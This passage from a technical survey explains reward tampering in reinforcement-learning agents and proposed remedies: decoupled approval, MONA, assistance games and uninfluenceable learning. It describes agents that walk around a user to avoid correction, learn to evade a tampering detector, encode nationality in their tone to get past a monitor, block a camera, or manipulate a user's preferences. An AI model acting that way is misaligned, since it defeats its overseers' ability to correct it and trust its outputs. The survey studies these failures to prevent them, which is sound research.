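In the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, the initial reward weights are −1 for diamonds and 1 for rocks. An ordinary agent flips the diamond weight to 1 and delivers everything, for an observed reward of 3. An agent that scores the same plan with the initial weights gets −1 + 2 = 1. It can get 2 by delivering only the rocks, so it has no reason to flip the weight.

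### Resisting a correction or accepting it

The designers also want the agent to pass the user, who will set the weights correctly. Whether it does so depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs, where TI stands for "time-inconsistency", a change in the agent's preferred plan from one step to the next:

- A TI-considering agent takes into account that a correction will change what it does later.
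- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will go on using its current reward function whatever happens.

Both score their predictions with the initial, incorrect weights.

| Route | What the TI-considering agent expects to deliver | Score | What the TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user | Two rocks | 2 | Two rocks | 2 |
| Passes the user | One diamond | −1 | Two rocks | 2 |

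The TI-considering agent doesn't tamper with the weights, since it stays off them. But it also walks around the user, which prevents the user from correcting its wrong objective, and it keeps gathering rocks.

The TI-ignoring agent gives both routes the same score, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In Everitt and colleagues' layout, the user is on the direct route, and the agent passes the user on its way to the rocks. At the next step, it plans with the corrected weights and delivers the diamond as intended. If it had already put rocks in the goal area, it would remove them.

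In the causal diagram for the TI-considering agent, a path runs A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ and on to the reward, because the new parameters change what the agent does next. The TI-ignoring agent plans its second action with Θ₁, so its diagram has no path from Θ₂ to the reward.

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals, and the TI-considering agent is an example. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that this argument holds only if the agent foresees the effects of changing its utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) and judges those effects by its current function. Designers of such an agent don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

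Ignoring future changes also has disadvantages. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to seek out a user who is off its route. It also has no reason to protect its reward function, so it might accidentally step on a weight if the shortest path crossed one. Even if it foresaw a correction, it would start moving rocks and have to undo the work later. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

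Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA naturally TI-considering. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will then choose the actions that look best, while SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes.

### What the result assumes

Both designs require the reward function to be private to the agent, so that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might otherwise change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. For instance, a trading partner might read the agent's code and refuse to trade unless the function rewards fairness. The agent could then have a reason to rewrite the function, even though it would still judge the deal by the old one.

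The reward must also depend only on the state of the task, not on the stored parameters. Suppose the current function adds 5 points whenever the stored diamond weight is 1. Setting the weight to 1 then earns 5 points under that function, so agents of both designs would do it.

For the TI-considering agent, we must also assume that the reward function carries no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with a weight to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful, such as where to find more rocks. A TI-ignoring agent that plans as if it will never see the later settings doesn't have this reason to tamper.

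These assumptions are easy to satisfy in a gridworld but harder to satisfy for a deployed assistant, whose developers and users read about how it works and respond to what they read.

### A test with learning agents

Most reinforcement-learning agents don't consult a reward function about imagined futures. They learn from whatever reward arrives, including a reward they have tampered with. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, added a check before the learning step. The agent has a learned model of its reward. When a reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program does the following:

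1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and the other without it.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour with the original agent's current reward model and its estimates of later reward.
3. It lets the agent learn from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds task, stepping on a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. A copy that trains on this experience starts to favour rocks. The current reward model still scores rocks at −1, so the copy does worse and the program discards the experience.

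The researchers tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each of which allowed agents to earn reward in unintended ways. Ordinary agents did so, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained directly on the intended reward.

The check is more reliable when the scores are more accurate. Suppose every score is within 1 point of the true value, and learning from an experience would lower the agent's intended return from 10 to 7. The copy without the experience scores at least 9 and the copy with it at most 8, so the program rejects the experience. In general, if the scores are accurate to within ε, the check rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. Nothing guarantees that ε is small for a complicated task.

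The agent also has to learn its first reward model from experience that contains no hacking. In the gridworlds, the researchers removed the opportunity to cheat during an initial period. In one gridworld, 300 steps of this training were enough in every run, but without any, the agent behaved like an ordinary one. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the flaws. The check made training on those tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

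Clean initial data may account for much of the success. When the researchers dropped the check and froze the reward model after the initial training, the agent matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Freezing failed where the model contained errors. The check can't correct every error either. If an agent steering the boat in Coast Runners had already learned to value the green blocks, the check would allow it to go in circles to hit them.

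One of the gridworlds contains a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. In that gridworld, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes, because judging the future by a fixed reward function doesn't help if the function receives false information.

### Rewards based on the history or on the agent's beliefs

In Everitt and colleagues' camera grid, the reward function relies on the latest camera view, to which the agent can add fake diamonds. One remedy is to give the function the whole history of observations and actions. It could then reward the agent only for moving one square up, then one square right, and stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would have the wrong history and earn nothing.

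Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably completes the task. However, a designer who knew that rule could program the agent to follow it instead of training it. A more useful function would recognise success however the agent achieved it, but doing so is difficult when the agent can affect how its observations relate to the world.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of its environment. He compares this to judging how happy his dogs are when he can't see them, based on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. When he watches a film, he sees many things that aren't real, but his belief about the dogs doesn't change. Similarly, an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens can remember that it put the picture there. If its reward depends on how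 many diamonds it believes are in the goal area, the picture doesn't increase its reward.

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three values, each true or false. The agent sees two of them and gets a reward for correctly guessing the third, which always equals the value one of the visible two had a step earlier. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses. While it watches the real values, it can always guess correctly. If it replaces what it sees, it has to rely on its model, and the environment departs from the usual pattern at random on 1% of steps. Its guesses would gradually get worse, so it expects less reward if it deceives itself.

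An agent no longer has this reason to watch its environment if the environment is completely predictable and the agent has learned the pattern. False observations would then neither help nor harm it. Hibbard also acknowledges that he shows the idea working in examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

A more serious difficulty is finding the right part of the agent's model. Hibbard considers a function that gives a reward of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designers have to write this function before the agent has learned anything, so they need a description that will later pick out whatever in the model represents John Smith and his health. The agent fails if the description matches nothing, and pursues the wrong objective if it matches the wrong thing.

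A reward function that interprets an agent's beliefs correctly can start to misread them when the agent's model is retrained. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model stores 90% confidence in one of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its model, and a TI-ignoring agent can avoid that reason in the same way as before. For both agents, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by getting into belief states that the function misreads. If no observation ever reveals whether the task is complete, the beliefs won't contain that information.

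### Asking about one action and taking another

Decoupled approval needs neither a readable model of the world nor a reward function that applies to imagined states. A supervisor gives each action a score for its overall desirability, including its long-term consequences. Since the score already covers the future, training only has to increase the next score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes this procedure for each step:

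1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
2. It takes one of them, which may change the feedback machinery.
3. The supervisor scores the other action as a choice for the situation the agent was in.
4. The score reaches the agent, with any corruption that the action taken has caused.
5. Training uses the score to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

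Take an agent that can either work, for which the supervisor gives 1, or press a button, for which the supervisor gives 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. If training judges the agent on what it does, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, and both actions equally likely, the scores are as follows:

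| Action the agent asks about | Score if it works | Score if it presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The button still raises the scores, but equally for both questions. If the agent presses with probability p, the average scores are 1 + 10p for work and 10p for pressing, so work scores 1 higher for any p. Training therefore moves the agent towards working, and the supervisor doesn't have to notice the button or know what it does.

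The algorithm has to account for changes in the policy during training. Suppose the agent chooses pressing 90% of the time in the first 100 steps and 10% of the time in the next 100, both when it acts and when it asks. Scores for questions about work average 10 in the first period and 2 in the second, while scores for questions about pressing average 9 and 1. Most questions about pressing fall in the first period, when scores are high, so over all 200 steps pressing averages 8.2 and work 2.8, even though work scores higher in each period.

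This can mislead an algorithm that keeps a running average of the scores. The researchers corrected their version of Q-learning by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. The corrected algorithm favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs on the example above, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

### How decoupled approval performed

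The researchers also tested decoupled approval on the Unlock Door task. The agent that read ordinary rewards from the blocks had a tampering rate of 78%, compared with 6% for the agent with a secure channel. The policy-gradient agents below adjust their action probabilities directly, while the Q-learning agents estimate how good each action is.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
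|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from training on approval, even without decoupling. An agent that only seeks approval for its next action has no reason to cross a room to reach the blocks. Agents trained with plain approval still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling roughly halved the tampering rate for Q-learning and cut it by two-thirds for policy gradients, to the level of the agent with a secure channel.

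In another task, Seek-Avoid, all the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. But the supervisor in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, while the one in Unlock Door ignored it. The researchers also generated 1,000 small random environments in which some states corrupted the feedback. Decoupled policy gradients achieved at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every environment, and plain approval reached that level in 35% of them.

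The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned each task from secure rewards. A human supervisor wouldn't know as accurately which action is best. Decoupling also makes supervision harder, since people have to judge actions whose consequences they never see. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score one by one.

### Penalising tampering directly

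A simpler idea is to detect tampering and punish it. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%. In a test beforehand, the detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen in training.

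An agent trained against the detector learned to evade it. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, instead of carrying one away. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The detector's accuracy had been measured on an agent that had no reason to evade it. Something similar happened when Ward and colleagues penalised a language model for the kind of cheating their monitor could recognise.

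The detector did help when the agent had little to gain from tampering. Adding it to the agent with the secure channel reduced disturbances of the blocks from 6% to 2%. The researchers therefore recommend using detection in addition to a design that doesn't reward tampering.

### When corruption favours some actions

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every score. The researchers think this assumption is too strong for many real situations, and they don't think it holds exactly even in their own simulated world. Changing the button shows how much decoupled approval depends on this assumption.

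Suppose pressing the button replaces every score with 10. If both actions are equally likely, work averages (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 and pressing averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Work still leads, but by less than before. If the agent presses with probability p, the lead is 1 − p, so it disappears only if the agent always presses.

Now suppose the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing. Work averages 1 and pressing averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent presses the button. If the agent is equally likely to do either, pressing averages 5, so decoupled approval trains it to press. Work scores higher only if the agent presses less than 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that a weaker form of their guarantee might hold if such "self-aggrandizing" actions are rare enough to begin with.

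Decoupling is better suited to corruption of the stored ratings than to changes in the user's preferences. A program that raises every rating by the same amount fits the original assumption. If an assistant persuades a user to enjoy flattery, the assumption fails because the user now gives higher scores to flattery in particular.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses approval to deal with a related problem. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets unwanted strategies that need at least two steps to earn a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes a later reward back to the earlier steps that made it possible. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. An action that sets up a hack that earns its reward three steps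 later gets no credit for that reward unless the overseer also thought the action was a good idea.

The researchers use causal influence diagrams to prove that, at each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action the agent takes, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

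Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both versions received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from how training used those rewards.

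In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to make its decision. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its score.

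The penalty may not have caused the ordinary model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still communicated nationality through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, involves tampering with a sensor. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both into the hole and earn 2. MONA agents delivered a single box as intended, but agents trained to plan further ahead blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the published data to recalculate the results for a version with neural networks. Ordinary training led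 to hacking in 91.5% of episodes, and MONA led to none.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's judgement with the result of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen copy's decision. Hacking returned even though training was still short-sighted, because the reward again depended on a later outcome. If the overseer watched the whole episode and based approval on the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

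This restriction limits what an agent can learn. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to get less reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition, and accept that loss where nobody can reliably tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

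MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still use its second step to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model that Ward and colleagues trained returned its solution and its test in one answer, so MONA wouldn't have removed its reason to weaken the test. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps, but a very capable agent might do something harmful in a step that looks small. An overseer also has to judge each extra step.

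A good overseer may be hard to supply. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this with approval from trained classifiers, as a developer without a perfect overseer would have to do. His best agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. He trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have learned too little either to hack or to complete the task. The results are therefore only weak evidence that learned approval is safe or that it can't work.

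## Learning an objective that is held in a person's mind

Under both current-reward-function optimisation and decoupled approval, the agent still maximises a number that some machine computes or delivers. A more ambitious proposal is for the agent to maximise what a person wants. Rewards, ratings and corrections then count only as evidence about that objective, as does everything else the person does. A file full of thumbs-up entries is useful to such an assistant only if it shows which answers the user likes.

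### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that this alone wouldn't make a robot helpful. A robot that watches people make coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently also teaches the robot little, because they never show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

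They proposed a game with two players, a human and a robot. Before the first move, a starting state and a parameter θ are drawn at random. θ describes what the human wants, so it corresponds to Θ*. Both players know the probability of each value of θ, but only the human sees the actual value. At each step both players act and get the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot sees the states and the human's actions but not the reward. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described this game as a formal version of a broader class called assistance games, which is the name most later papers use.

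In one example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that knows this rule and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, 50 of each to be worth 50, and 90 paperclips to be worth 15, so it makes staples.

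The human can do better by using the first move to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. Over both moves, staples alone are worth 92 × (1 − θ) and the mixture is worth 51, so the human should switch to the mixture once θ reaches 41/92, and to paperclips above 51/92. The human's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them in.

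Larger games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exponentially faster way to compute the best play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these algorithms guarantee about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

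### Why forging the evidence gains nothing

Suppose the human's move reaches the robot through a file, and the robot overwrites the file before reading it. This does not change θ. The robot knows that it wrote the entry itself, so it learns nothing about θ and keeps its original estimate of 1/2. Its best option is then to make 50 of each, with an expected value of 50. If it had read the file, it would have expected 75, 50 or 75, each with probability 1/3, for an average of about 66.7. Tampering therefore lowers its expected value by about 16.7.

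Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. Their diagram replaces the implemented reward function Θₜ with a node for the data that the user provides at each step, and arrows run from Θ* to both the data and the rewards. The data can affect the rewards only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative, as with Mr Jones and his weather forecast. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct-learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can, whereas the TI-considering agent walked around the user.

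The result depends on the same three assumptions as current-reward-function optimisation, applied to the user's data instead of a stored reward function.

Treating the reward as evidence isn't enough to remove the incentive to tamper with it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an earlier design in which the agent also used its reward to learn what to value, but removing the incentive still required a constraint on the agent's actions. The robot with the file has no such incentive because it accounts for its own interference when it interprets the entry.

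### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that learns its objective by a cruder rule can steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that yields 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts one that yields only 1, because success as a doctor is harder. A reward-maximising child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother, and so control which objective it learns.

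Now subtract 1 from both reward functions if the child asks the mother, perhaps because she lives further away.

| Whom the child asks | Reward by the banker function | Reward by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under either function.

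In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this learning process is "riggable", because the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions merely help to reveal which environment it is in. Write h for the complete history of actions and observations, μ for a possible environment, and R for a possible reward function. The learning process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

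P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

If the child instead believes that the parents agree, and that they are equally likely to favour either career, the same rule becomes uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer reveals a fact that was already settled. The paperclip robot is in a similar position. After it sees the human's move, its estimate of θ is 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 with equal probability, which averages to the 1/2 it started with.

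A process can also be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose each parent independently has a 50% chance of answering "banker". The child can't shift the odds by choosing which parent to ask, but if the parents would give different answers, that choice still determines the career. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared the distinction between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes to that between a treatment with no average effect and one with no effect on any individual.

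Armstrong and colleagues use a chess program to show why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether the program plays white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each colour remains equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

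They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty, as the child did by asking the mother. But for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do so. A relabelling changes the reward functions but keeps the structure of the learning, for example by subtracting 1 for asking the mother. An agent that can rig its learning may therefore act against every candidate objective, but it does not necessarily do so.

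### Asking what the person would have said

A counterfactual, a question about what would have happened otherwise, can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge the note and choose its own reward function. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note no longer helps, because the forgery is not evidence of what the person would have written.

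More generally, the designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent then has an incentive to influence real feedback only to make it more informative about this hypothetical feedback. On their grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the weights, so it delivers the diamond.

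Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Taking the money earned 10 under the banker function, taking the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracted 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked either parent gave each function a weight of one half. The harmless policy was to walk to the mother, so the right career was defined as whatever she would say.

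| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its true reward | True reward with counterfactual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

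In the second row, the ordinary agent has learned what the answer would be, and avoids hearing it because half of 10 is more than 1. The third row is weaker evidence for counterfactual learning, since the researchers stipulated that the mother was right. If the harmless policy had been to visit the father, his answers would have counted instead, so someone still has to choose that policy well.

With this method, the designers don't have to specify how the person's wants produce their feedback. The agent can learn to predict the feedback, provided that the same causes would operate under the harmless policy. But the agent may ignore real corrections. For example, a cleaning robot that floods a kitchen may ignore its owner's instruction to stop using the hose, because the owner might never have given that instruction if the robot had stayed in its cupboard.

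Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. The agent would then have no reason to resist users replacing a faulty process with one that kept the current reward function.

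### When the model of the person is wrong

A direct-learning agent needs a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. It can't check this model against Θ*, which it never observes, so the designers have to supply the model. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks an action of value v with probability proportional to exp(βv). Better actions are more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, someone choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time.

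A wrong β may do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the error multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. If a person's β is half what the agent assumes, they will seem to care half as much about everything, but the agent can still rank their options correctly.

The agent may also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose someone who likes short journeys takes a 10-minute route because the only alternative takes 20 minutes. An agent that thinks a 5-minute route was available will infer that they like long journeys. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the agent mistakes a person's feedback for the worst they could have given and moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want. The paper also finds that some of these errors are less harmful than others,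 so designers might deliberately err in the safer direction.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward can't be worth much less than the large one. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality made people's goals much harder to infer than the irrationality itself did. The irrationality sometimes made them easier to infer.

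People may also change how they act once they know that the agent is learning from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's interpretation of an action depends on the human's whole policy. If someone who ignores the robot makes one paperclip and one staple, θ is exactly 1/2, but if a teacher does the same, θ can be anything from 41/92 to 51/92. People may also still be learning the task themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) accounts for this, whereas earlier methods assumed that a person's policy stays the same.

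Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a model can predict a person's behaviour almost exactly and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. When actions are continuous, they can always construct such a case by altering the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data. They think real biases are unlikely to alter behaviour in this way.

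The hopeful answer assumes that the probabilities of actions respond smoothly to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. In that case,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures the average difference between the person's actual and assumed behaviour, and c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people lead to better guarantees. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails, but small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward in their simulations or with data from real people.

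The bound applies to the inferred parameters, not to the results of acting on them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true reward. This matters for a very capable agent, which may be able to reach situations unlike any in which people demonstrated what they wanted.

### When false evidence looks sincere

The robot that overwrote the file knew that the new entry was false, but an agent that doesn't know its evidence is false can produce the same outcome as one that tampers deliberately. *REALab*'s agents carried blocks around because this raised the reward they read, but an agent whose only objective is to satisfy a person might also settle in a state where its readings are wrong.

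*CIRL wireheading*, an Alignment Forum post, gives an example with two states. In the good state, the agent sees the person's actions correctly. In the corrupt state, the person tries to move the agent out, but the agent sees an action that would keep it there. The agent concludes that the person likes the corrupt state, and stays. Nothing the person does in the good state can correct this belief, because none of their actions there lead to the corrupt state.

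One commenter objected that the problem depends on letting the agent go somewhere the person can't. The post's author replied that the agent could also end up there by chance, as long as it was able to stay. Another commenter thought a person who acts against their own preferences would be a better example than a faulty observation. The author agreed that one could model a person influenced by drugs or propaganda in much the same way.

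*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a more general result about an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. If the agent can't tell which states give false readings, it may settle in the state that looks best even when that state is the worst. With ten states that might be corrupt and a maximum reward of 1, the average loss can be 0.9 per step, the same as for an agent that maximises the observed reward.

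As a remedy, the same paper proposes letting the agent learn about a state's value from other states. If at most one state gives false readings and the agent can check a value from three different states, at least two of the readings are correct, so it can go with the majority. In general, it needs more than 2q readings if up to q states are corrupt, or just one from a state known to be safe. Assistance games provide some evidence of this kind, because a person's choice shows how they value the states it could lead to. But the argument assumes that errors come from particular states. If a person has the same bias in every state, the readings may all be wrong in the same way, and taking the majority would not correct them.

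### Wanting to know too much

An agent that wants better evidence may use undesirable methods to get it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Their proof doesn't rule this out, since an interrogation could make the data more informative. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule it out either, because it prevents the agent from choosing what it learns but not from speeding up the learning in harmful ways.

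One reply is that an assistance-game agent also counts harm to the human, because it maximises the human's reward. After seeing the human's move, the paperclip robot expects about 66.7. If it knew θ exactly, it would expect about 67.8. Further questions are therefore worth at most 1.1 on average, and the robot won't ask them if they would bother the human more than that. This protection works only if the robot knows roughly how much people mind being questioned, and it is weaker when the stakes are high, because the information is then worth more.

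### Recorded actions and their purpose

Michael Cohen thinks his argument about the camera and the magic box also applies to agents that learn from human behaviour. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises concerns about several approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, and Cohen explained why in his Hear This Idea interview. Suppose an agent receives recordings of what people do and tries to infer the purpose of their actions. It might conclude that people act to bring about things that are good for them. But every action it has seen also caused a recording of a human-like action to enter its machine, so it might conclude that this was the purpose. In that case, it would take over the machine to make sure such recordings kept arriving.

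Cohen concedes that an agent might initially find the second explanation less plausible than in the case of reward. One possible reason is that almost any action would produce a recording, so a wish to be recorded explains little about why people choose their actions. The designers of an assistance game also decide which values of θ are possible. If θ only compares paperclips with staples, no value of θ represents a wish to be recorded. This protection weakens as designers widen the range of θ to cover everything a person might want.

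### A fixed objective

All these guarantees assume that the agent can't change the objective it is learning about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so it keeps the value it had before the first move. Everitt and colleagues analyse a fixed task and draw no arrow into Θ*. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends on the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. Counterfactual learning meets the assumption by definition, because the agent's actions can't alter what the person would have said under the harmless policy. As a result, the agent may also disregard a real change of mind.

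Suppose the robot could persuade someone with θ = 1/2 to care only about staples, changing θ to 0. It could then make 90 staples, worth 90 to that person, whereas the most value it could produce before was 50. The rules of the assistance game do not include this kind of persuasion.

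## Satisfying a preference or changing it

If a robot persuades its owner to care only about staples and then makes staples, the owner will sincerely approve. *REALab* gives a more familiar example, in which an assistant gets its user addicted to games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings rise. An assistant that worked hard on its user's original requests would also get high ratings, so the ratings don't show whether an assistant satisfied its user's original preferences or changed them.

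A changed preference can be compared only with another preference that the same person held earlier, will hold later, or would have held in other circumstances, and somebody has to decide which of these to use as the standard.

### One behaviour, several explanations

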